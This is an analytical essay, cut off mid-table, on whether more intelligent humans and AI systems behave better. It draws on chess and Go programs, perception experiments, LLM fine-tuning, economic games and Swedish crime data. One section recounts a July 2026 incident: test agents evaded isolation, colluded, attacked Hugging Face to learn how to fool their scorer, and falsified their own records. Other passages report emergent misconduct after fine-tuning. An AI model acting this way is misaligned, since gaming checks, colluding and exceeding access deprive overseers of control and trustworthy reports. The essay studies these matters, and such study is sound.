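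We can't see that someone's grammar is better than ours unless we know that our own sentence is wrong, and if we knew that, we would have written it differently. Dunning has argued that people are therefore better at spotting poor performers than superior ones. He calls this the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

However, people can learn who is abler without understanding what makes them better. A patient who knows no medicine can find out which surgeon's patients survive, and a beginner can see that Deep Blue beat Kasparov. This works only where someone records the results and those results measure the right thing. If two advisers recommend opposite policies and the results won't be known for thirty years, a less able listener has to judge the arguments themselves, which Dunning's work suggests she will do badly.

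### Learning from machines that play better than anyone

In chess and Go, researchers can study players far better than any human, which they can't do by comparing students. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That gap implies that a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600. Programs can earn such a rating only by playing one another, so nobody has checked that figure in games against people.

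These programs surprised even the best players. In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it calculated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing, as *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports. One of Deep Blue's games in 1997 so astonished Kasparov that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he kept up for nearly twenty years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. The same paper quotes Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player in 2017, who said after losing to a later version of AlphaGo that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 89 games to 11. So the version that beat Ke Jie was still far from perfect play, but he could hardly have discovered that by playing it.

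Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find out whether people can learn what such a program knows and they don't. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess without studying any human games. When it considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and chooses one. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger along the line it chose than along the lines it rejected. If $z_t^{+}$ is the activity at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ the activity at the same step of a rejected line, they looked for the vector $v$ that solves

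$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v^{\top}z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Minimizing the sum of the absolute values in $v$ makes most of them zero, so the pattern involves as little of the network as possible. Each such vector is a candidate for a concept that guides a plan.

Most of the candidate concepts might be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues kept only those that passed two tests. Seeing examples of the concept had to help another AI learn more quickly how to play similar positions, and the concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They then collected positions that illustrated each concept. In one of these, most strong players would continue their attack on the enemy king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen and began to regroup its pieces on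 the other side of the board. This took the pressure off the king and gave the opponent time to respond, but it was the only way to keep the advantage.

Four leading grandmasters took part. They first solved a set of puzzles based on these positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the paper, the four grandmasters' scores rose as follows:

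| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The four grandmasters' average score rose from 24 to about 47 per cent. All four improved, but the percentages suggest sets of only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth grandmaster's gain may have been a single puzzle. No comparison group solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement could also be due to practice or to easier puzzles in the final set.

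The grandmasters' scores before the lesson are better evidence about prediction than their improvement is. A grandmaster who looks for the best move is also making his best forecast of what AlphaZero will play. These were some of the strongest players alive, and they had as much information about the position as AlphaZero did, but they matched its move only about a quarter of the time. Schut and colleagues had picked positions where humans would find AlphaZero's choice unfamiliar, so the grandmasters would presumably have done much better in ordinary positions. But even after seeing examples, they missed more than half of the moves. Their comments showed that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans once they had seen them, but this did not mean they could have predicted them.

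However, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many of the patterns AlphaZero developed correspond to concepts human players use, though nobody had put those concepts into the network. Human players and AlphaZero have the same rules and the same goal, so some overlap isn't surprising. We can't assume that a mind with other goals in a less restricted setting would overlap with ours as much.

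Go provides evidence from many more players. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to simulate 58 billion game patterns and compare each move's estimated chance of leading to a win with that of the move the program would have made. The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before, and these new moves became more closely linked to good decisions.

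This method measures the quality of a move by the program's evaluation, so a player who merely copied the program would count as better. The program beats everyone and its evaluations are the best available, which makes this less of a problem. But the results can't fully distinguish understanding a strategy from memorizing it.

*Computers and chess masters* reviews two studies that help explain where the improvement came from. In one, the quality of play stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program of this kind became available. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points above its earlier level. Younger players improved much more than older ones. The other study compared professionals who could use the new program with players serving in the South Korean army, who couldn't. The soldiers didn't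 improve significantly.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so players had most of a year to study those games before their own play began to improve. They improved once they could give a program their own positions as often as they liked and see what it would play instead, so apparently seeing a superior player's moves wasn't enough. Someone who wants to forecast a future superintelligence has no such program to consult. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* adds that games are still a rare example of people adopting strategies that machines discovered. Games have fixed rules and let players test a new idea in an afternoon, unlike politics or war.

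### What people expect of a mind made more intelligent

In chess and Go, the program's goal is never in doubt. Myers and Everett asked whether people expect a more intelligent agent to be more moral, a question the game studies leave out. They ran nine experiments and publicly registered all of them beforehand. They report 3,895 participants in total, but the numbers for the separate studies add up to 3,913.

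Four of the nine studies were pilots about AI alone. In one, participants read that experts expected AI either to surpass human intelligence or never to come close to it. Those who read that AI would surpass it rated future AI as more moral (3.20 versus 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 7), more trustworthy and considerably more dangerous. Another pilot described an imaginary system called OmegaAI as either brilliant or useless at designing vaccines. Participants again rated the brilliant version as more moral, but Myers and Everett note that people may have been responding to the good a vaccine does rather than to the intelligence needed to design it, so they described intelligence more generally in the later studies.

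The main studies compared OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In Study 1a, 695 people read that experts had tested Tom or OmegaAI and found either extremely high or very low intelligence, or extremely high or very low morality. People rated OmegaAI's morality 3.49 when it was described as very intelligent and 2.55 when it was described as unintelligent. Tom's ratings were 4.85 and 4.25. Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. A $d$ of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. It was 0.76 for OmegaAI and 0.64 for Tom.

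In Study 1b, each participant rated an agent before and after a sudden change. Participants first read about an agent with very low intelligence, either Tom or OmegaAI. Then a new pill gave Tom superhuman intelligence, or a breakthrough in machine learning did something similar for OmegaAI. OmegaAI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54, while Tom's rose only from 3.99 to 4.22. Other participants read about a sudden increase in morality instead and expected the agent to have become more intelligent too.

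People who say that a clever machine is moral might only mean that it knows what humans consider right. To check this, Myers and Everett asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately in the remaining studies. They also told participants to take intelligence to mean nothing except the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Study 2b repeated the pill and the machine-learning breakthrough with these changes. Myers and Everett's supplement gives the average ratings:

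| Rating, from 1 to 7 | OmegaAI before | OmegaAI after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.48 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Danger | 4.68 | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.87 |

Participants expected a large rise in moral competence for both OmegaAI and Tom, with a $d$ of about 1.5, which is reasonable for a more intelligent agent. They also expected a rise in motivation, with a $d$ of 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect this. Nothing in the definition implied that the agent's goals had improved, yet participants expected it to care more about other people. In Study 2a, where each person read about only one level of intelligence, the effect on motivation was nearly the same for both agents, at just under 0.9.

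In Study 3, 365 people used a slider from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased" to rate how much the boost in intelligence would change the agent. They expected moral motivation to increase by about as much in OmegaAI ($d$ of 0.92) as in Tom (0.89). People therefore endorsed the inference when asked about it directly, so it wasn't merely an unnoticed drift between two sets of ratings.

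The wording of the questions may have exaggerated this result a little. One question about motivation asked how fair the agent was and mentioned being "unbiased and impartial". Someone might expect an intelligent machine to be unbiased, as an accurate thermometer is, without thinking that it cares about anyone. The starting point may also have contributed, because participants in Studies 1b and 2b first imagined an AI of very low intelligence, which they may have thought too simple to care about anything. If so, some of the later increase would mean only that they now thought the AI was capable of having motives.

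A pilot study that began with an AI slightly better than the chatbots of the time is a better guide to what people expect of superintelligence. When this AI suddenly became "super intelligent", its morality rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46, a $d$ of 0.22. Its trustworthiness rating fell slightly, and its danger rating rose from 4.06 to 4.89. In Studies 1a and 1b, participants rated even the highly intelligent OmegaAI as less moral than an average person.

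### Trust and danger

Ratings of trust and danger did not consistently move in opposite directions. In Study 2b, OmegaAI's boost made people trust it much more, but they rated it only slightly less dangerous, and the evidence for that decrease was weak. Tom's pill didn't reliably increase their trust in him, and it made him seem more dangerous even though they thought he had become better motivated. In Study 3, participants expected the boost to make both agents more trustworthy and more dangerous.

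Myers and Everett suggest this happens because intelligence has two opposite effects on perceived danger. A more intelligent agent can do more harm, but people also expect it to be less inclined to. This fits the results of Study 3, where people who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness and a smaller rise in danger. But the balance between the two effects varied across the nine studies. Higher intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four, slightly less dangerous in two and no different in three.

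The article and its supplement differ on some details. The article says that higher intelligence made Tom seem less dangerous in Study 1a, but in the supplement his danger rating was 3.40 when he was intelligent and 3.18 when he wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The article also says that intelligence increased trust in every study, but trust fell in the pilot.

People may also object to superhuman intelligence in humans. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments on imaginary brain implants that improved memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. Participants mostly approved of implants that treated a problem, and even of ones that raised someone to the best human level, but they were more opposed to implants that took someone beyond it. Myers and Everett summarize the results as showing that people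 with superhuman abilities seemed immoral and less than human, the opposite of their own finding for AI.

They suggest that changing a human being offends a sense of purity or naturalness that doesn't apply to machines. But Tom also became superhuman by artificial means, and he seemed slightly more moral afterwards. The questions people were asked may explain more of the difference. Koverola and colleagues asked whether people approved of the implants, whether they thought them fair and how human the recipient seemed. Someone might think it unfair that a rich student can buy a perfect memory, yet not expect him to treat his friends badly. Tom also began with very low intelligence, so part of the pill's effect may have looked like a treatment, which Koverola's participants accepted.

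Everyone in Myers and Everett's studies lived in Britain and answered online. According to their data deposit, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, this was in 2023, when most people had used chatbots for a year at most. Participants read a few paragraphs about an imaginary agent and answered by moving a slider or picking a number. They didn't have to make a real decision, such as whether to let a machine manage their savings. Because OmegaAI doesn't exist, nobody can check whether they predicted it well. We can only ask whether real AI models that have become more capable since then have also become better behaved.

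## How AI systems have behaved as they became more capable

Unlike predictions about the imaginary OmegaAI, forecasts about real models can be checked, and several have been wrong. Some of the forecasters build or study the models for a living.

### Guessing where a model will succeed

People who use a language model have to guess which tasks it can handle, usually after seeing it do a few others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

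Participants often generalized as they might about a person. When they saw a model solve an economics problem, they became more confident that it could do arithmetic. Llama 2, a model from Meta, solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly answered that David Hume based morality on sympathy, but it failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stuck a knife in someone's heart or a parent who took away their son's games for skipping school.

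Because of such surprises, a more capable model can give worse results in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. If she trusts the second model with all three subjects and uses it equally often for each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

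Vafa and colleagues trained a small program to imitate how participants revised their estimates, and used it to work out how well people would predict eight real models. They scored each prediction by

$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $b$ is the person's confidence that it will be right, and $\alpha$ is the extra weight on wrong answers. The total is rescaled so that perfect predictions would score 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When $\alpha$ was 99, which suits a user who relies on a model only if she is at least 99 per cent sure it will be right, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

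Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the gap is very small. Because the score puts so much weight on wrong answers, it almost entirely measures how much people doubted those answers. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people would have given them a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right. So GPT-4's failures were about as hard to foresee as Alpaca's, even though GPT-4 was far more capable. The score also doesn't reflect how many mistakes a model makes, and GPT-4 made fewer. All eight models are now several generations old, and people may have become better at foreseeing failures with practice.

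### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow task. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they expect this to change how the model does that task and little else. The insecure-code model described earlier was a counterexample. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then misbehaved in general. Marks and colleagues' explanation, that the model had learned to play a malicious character, is plausible, but they already knew the result when they offered it.

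Later experiments have made the problem easier to detect. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found a single pattern of internal activity behind such misconduct in a model called Qwen2.5. Adding the pattern to a well-behaved version of the model made up to half of its answers harmful or otherwise unacceptable, and removing it from the misbehaving version ended the misconduct. A developer who knew the pattern could look for it instead of guessing from the training data. But three of the six studies the survey compares found that the misconduct began abruptly during training, so a check made shortly beforehand might find nothing wrong.

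Someone could accurately forecast how often a model will misbehave and still not know what kind of misconduct to expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct can differ substantially in the kinds they produce. One might mostly give dangerous medical advice, for example, while another mostly deceives its users.

According to the survey, the effect also grows with model size. A larger model apparently generalizes more from the same bad examples. We would expect the opposite if greater ability made a model more resistant to bad influences.

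### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. An agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the testing organization METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

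OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and meant to isolate them from one another. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible under the rules. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its security safeguards switched off for the test.

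Theorists had predicted this kind of conduct. If instrumental convergence holds, an agent that wants to pass a test will also want information about the test, access to more computers, allies, and control over the evidence against it. The agents sought all of these. A reader of Bostrom's 2012 paper could have predicted much of this list without knowing what a language model was, but not which companies would be involved or the order of events.

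The details surprised even specialists. One of the three investigators had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and perhaps left each other occasional notes. She had also assumed they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks.

But the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they had got an answer by a forbidden method. The scorer made no such check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A forecaster using Dennett's intentional stance could not have predicted this just from knowing that the agents wanted to pass. The forecaster would also have needed to know what they believed, including their mistake about the scorer, which they had picked up partly from a published paper about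 the test.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so a forecaster who assumed that each agent cared only about its own result would also have been wrong. Often these agents had little to lose, since they thought they had already spoiled their own chances, and at least one decided that the risk was too high and withdrew. But many also seemed inclined to help their peers in general. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. If that is the explanation, a habit that was useful in training spread to a setting where nobody wanted it, much as GPT-4o's misconduct spread beyond code. The investigators didn't look into this, because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

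According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack soon joined in. In the terms used earlier, those that joined had enough moral competence to see that the attack was wrong but too little moral motivation to stay out of it.

That reading of the agents' motives is less certain than the count of messages. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the agents had also falsified small parts of their own records while testing ways to deceive the scorer. We also can't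 tell from the incident whether more capable models behave worse, because nobody gave a less capable model the same opportunity. A less capable model might have been just as willing to cheat but failed to find a way.

### Agreement with human moral judgements

Studies that compare many models are more encouraging, at least about moral judgement. Several use dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't spare everyone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on these dilemmas.

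They calculated how strongly each of nine features affected a model's choices, such as whether the potential victims were young or old, humans or pets, and many or few. For humans versus pets, the figure for people was about 0.6, which means that replacing pets with humans made people about 60 percentage points more likely to spare the group. If $m_i$ is a model's figure for feature $i$ and $h_i$ is the human figure, the model's distance from people is

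$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}(m_i-h_i)^2}$$

so a model that weighed everything as people do would have a distance of 0.

Among models whose size was public, the larger ones tended to be closer to people. Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for most of the smaller ones. But newer models weren't reliably closer than older ones. The best version of GPT-4 had a distance of 0.6, while the later GPT-4o was at 0.9 to 1.0. An update to one of the small Llama models doubled its distance, from 0.8 to 1.6.

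Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 versions of models, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. If $S$ is the number of parameters, the trend was

$$D\propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer to people, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially the small ones.

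Being closer to people in this sense probably doesn't mean being better. On average, people preferred to spare those who were fit and of high social status. Several models favoured less fit people, which increased their distance, though many readers would think this no worse morally. GPT-4's distance also increased because it favoured humans over pets more strongly than people did. The distance measures how well a model reproduces typical human verdicts. Since models learn to predict human writing, we would expect a better predictor to reproduce these verdicts better, just as it would be better at guessing how people vote. Reproducing them is a form of moral competence, and none of these models had anything to gain or lose by its answer.

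### Cooperation in economic games

Models do have something to gain in the games that Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave them, if only points. In their public goods game, four players each receive the same sum $e$ and either keep it or put it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If $c_i$ is 1 when player $i$ contributes and 0 when she doesn't, she ends up with

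$$e(1-c_i)+\frac{2e}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}c_j$$

A player gets back only half a point for each point she contributes, so she does better by keeping her points whatever the others do. But the players would all double their points if everyone contributed, and gain nothing if no one did.

In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away, but in only 33 per cent of trials when they had it work through the decision in 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by nearly 58 per cent.

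They then compared models from four companies with versions that reason before they answer. Besides the public goods game, the models played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give away, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
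|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every comparison. Three further games measured whether models would pay to punish unfair players, which helps keep a group cooperating. The results were mixed. For example, when a player had treated a third party unfairly, o1 punished them in 59 per cent of trials and GPT-4o in 98 per cent, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its ordinary one.

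Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1, the better reasoner, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but GPT-4o gradually contributed less. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less, and in groups with two of each model, cooperation eventually fell below 50 per cent.

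These results don't show that reasoning makes models selfish in general. A model trained on economics textbooks may treat the game as an exam question, to which the standard answer is to keep the money. In one of the trials with GPT-4o, the last step the model proposed was to ensure its self-interest, which practically guarantees a selfish choice. No real person lost anything either. In some cases, the differences between companies' models are also larger than the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek V3 cooperated in 3 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas without reasoning, while Claude cooperated in 96 per cent with it, which we wouldn't expect if reasoning ability determined conduct.

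In the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas, o1 followed much the same pattern as GPT-4o, but it cooperated about a fifth as often in the public goods game. Their answers to the dilemmas would not have predicted this difference.

### Consistent preferences and erratic failures

If more capable models had steadier preferences, we could at least predict their behaviour, good or bad, from what they had done before. Mazeika and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that more capable models had more coherent preferences. They examined models' choices across a wide range of scenarios to see whether the choices fit a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the model always chooses the outcome with the higher number. No such function exists for a model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea.

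If a utility function fits a model's choices, a forecaster needs only a hundred numbers to predict its choice in each of the 4,950 pairs that a hundred outcomes can make. But consistent preferences can still be bad ones, such as a miser's. The choices were also hypothetical, so during a long task a model might act on different preferences from those it stated.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes and came to a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the resulting error into two parts:

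$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, while one whose wrong answers are scattered at random has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They think a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show bias, while failures caused by variance would be more like industrial accidents.

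Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were right about equally often.

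In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A larger model can be more reliable overall even though it is harder to predict how it will fail. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.20, three-quarters of it variance. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, but the variance itself has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15.

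Both findings can be true, because a capable model may have steady preferences about outcomes and still go wrong unpredictably on a long task. In that case, as models became more capable, we could predict more confidently that they would succeed and what they would choose if asked, but we would have little idea what they would do when they failed.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently than to cause accidents. Their experiments support this only for tasks where the right answer was clear and the developers had rewarded the right thing. They say that consistent errors might dominate if developers reward the wrong thing. The Hugging Face incident, six months later, looks more like that case. The agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, and hundreds of them spent days working towards the same unwanted aim. Chance probably affected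 which agents found the message board, but after that most of them behaved alike.

### Safety training as a rival explanation

Even where more capable models do behave better, their capability may not be the cause. Developers also train models to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and give answers that people approve of, and they have put more work into this as models have become more capable. Myers and Everett think this work largely explains why more capable models agree more with human moral intuitions. They also say that a highly capable model without such training doesn't show the same agreement. If they are right, people who trust a model because it is intelligent may be right to trust today's products, but mainly because of how those products were trained. They would be wrong to trust a model whose developer had skipped the safety work to save money.

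Takemoto tried to address part of this problem. He compared models within the same family, which usually share much of their training, and mostly still found that larger ones were closer to people. He also found that release date made no difference once he accounted for size, although it would have if training methods had been improving the results. But 95 per cent of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. A company may also give its largest model more safety training than a small one released on the same day. And he chose instruction-trained models wherever he could, because models without that training often give unreliable answers to such questions. His results therefore can't show the effect of size alone.

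Suppose $C$ is how well a model behaves, $K$ is its capability and $T$ is the training it has had in how to behave, with 0 for none and a negative number for training that rewards misconduct. A simple way to relate them is

$$C=\beta_0+\beta_1K+\beta_2T+\beta_3KT$$

If intelligence itself makes models behave better, $\beta_1$ should be positive, and more capable models should behave better even when $T$ is 0. If ability only makes models learn more from whatever training they get, $\beta_1$ should be about zero and $\beta_3$ positive, so more capable models would behave better after good training and worse after bad training. $K$ and $T$ rise together among commercial models, so the newest ones should behave best under either explanation.

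To separate these explanations, researchers would need models of several sizes, all initially trained on the same text. At each size, they would give some models good training in conduct, give others none and train the rest on bad examples, then compare how the models acted when misconduct would benefit them. None of the studies described here did all of this. The fine-tuning experiments cover the training on bad examples, and the reported increase in misconduct with model size fits the explanation that ability amplifies training. Claude's results in the economic games are also useful because they hold training fixed, comparing the same model with and without extended thinking. Claude was slightly less cooperative when it reasoned more.

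Safety training doesn't guarantee good conduct in a capable model either. Wijk and colleagues report that neither model in the Hugging Face attack was a "helpful-only" version, meaning one trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones.

The full comparison would be hard to carry out. A model with no training in conduct has read a lot of human writing about right and wrong, so its $T$ isn't 0. Measuring $C$ may be even harder, because a capable model may work out that researchers are testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to discover how a scorer would judge them, and a model that did the same in a test of its conduct could get a high score without being any better behaved.

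## Do more intelligent people, and groups of them, behave better?

In people, the effects of ability are hard to separate from those of upbringing, much as the effects of capability in language models are hard to separate from those of safety training. But researchers can compare brothers who grew up in the same home, and Sweden's records make this possible for most men in a certain age range.

### Crime

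Until 2007 Sweden required its young men to enlist for military service, which included taking an intelligence test. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with their convictions for violent crime up to 2009. The scores run from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Among the men compared with a full brother, those with a conviction averaged 3.9 and the rest 5.2. That gap is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, although the paper's conclusion describes it as more than one.

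Frisell and colleagues modelled a man's chance of having a conviction as

$$P=\Phi(a+\beta C)$$

where $C$ is his score and $\Phi$ uses the normal curve to turn any number into a probability. In the ordinary comparison between men, $\beta$ was −0.19. Between full brothers it was −0.10. To see what this means, suppose that 5.5 per cent of men with an average score have a conviction. For men who score two points lower, the first figure implies about 11 per cent and the second about 8 per cent.

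Some of this drop would occur even if family background had nothing to do with crime. Every test score contains some luck, and since brothers tend to have similar ability, luck makes up more of the difference between their scores. If $r$ is the test's reliability (the share of the variation in scores that isn't luck) and $\rho$ is the correlation between brothers' scores, then without any family influence the coefficient between brothers should be

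$$\beta_w=\beta\,\frac{r-\rho}{r(1-\rho)}$$

The correlation was 0.49 for full brothers, and Frisell and colleagues think the reliability was between 0.8 and 0.9, which gives an expected coefficient between −0.14 and −0.17. The actual coefficient of −0.10 is weaker, so something that brothers share must explain part of the link between ability and crime, but 60 to 70 per cent of the expected coefficient remains. The results for half-brothers fit this explanation, with a coefficient of −0.13 for those who grew up together and −0.16 for those who grew up apart.

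The influence the brothers share is probably not money. Adjusting for family income, having a single mother and town size hardly changed the result. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a Finnish comparison of siblings drawn from more than 650,000 people, also reports no causal link between family income and arrests for violent crime. Frisell and colleagues suggest that parenting may matter more, though they had no data on it.

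Comparing brothers also can't rule out most genetic explanations, because full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people. One brother may have inherited more impulsiveness than the other, which could lower his test score and get him into more fights. In that case, raising his score wouldn't make him less violent.

### Who gets caught?

Conviction records leave out offenders who avoid arrest or conviction. Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018), in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, found that young Americans with higher verbal scores were more likely to avoid arrest for the crimes they committed. Frisell and colleagues think a similar bias probably exaggerates their own result, because less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under interrogation.

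Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether detection could explain the whole link between IQ and crime. They compared 13-year-olds who had a police record, others who had offended without getting one, and others who hadn't offended. Both groups of offenders had lower average IQs than the non-offenders, and didn't differ significantly from each other. This is good evidence that detection isn't the whole explanation, although clever adults may hide fraud better than clever 13-year-olds hide theft. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* also reports that IQ correlates consistently with both self-reported crime and official records. It adds that offenders score much lower than other people on verbal tests but close to average on nonverbal ones, which we wouldn't expect from a general effect of intelligence.

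However, *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) found that 465 people with very high IQ scores reported more offences and more arrests, but fewer convictions, than 756 people with average scores. The study covered eight acts that the researchers classed as violent crimes, including robbery, serious assault and attempted suicide. The high scorers came from a high-IQ society, elite universities and prisons, so the study doesn't show how often very intelligent people in general commit crimes. The gap between arrests and convictions is more informative, because it suggests that intelligence also helps people avoid conviction after they are arrested.

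### Giving and voting

Avoiding violence is a low standard of good behaviour. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) tested whether Swedish men with higher intelligence scores at military enlistment also do more for other people. They used tax records to see whether about 1.2 million men had each given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, and vehicle records to see whether their households had an environmentally friendly car. For about 857,000 of these men, they also checked who had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election.

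All three behaviours were more common at each higher step on the scale. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to have given to charity as men with the lowest. Elinder and Erixson then compared 5,890 pairs of male twins, adjusting for a measure of personality from the same enlistment. The table gives the relative increase in each behaviour for one extra standard deviation of ability.

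| Behaviour | All men | Within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
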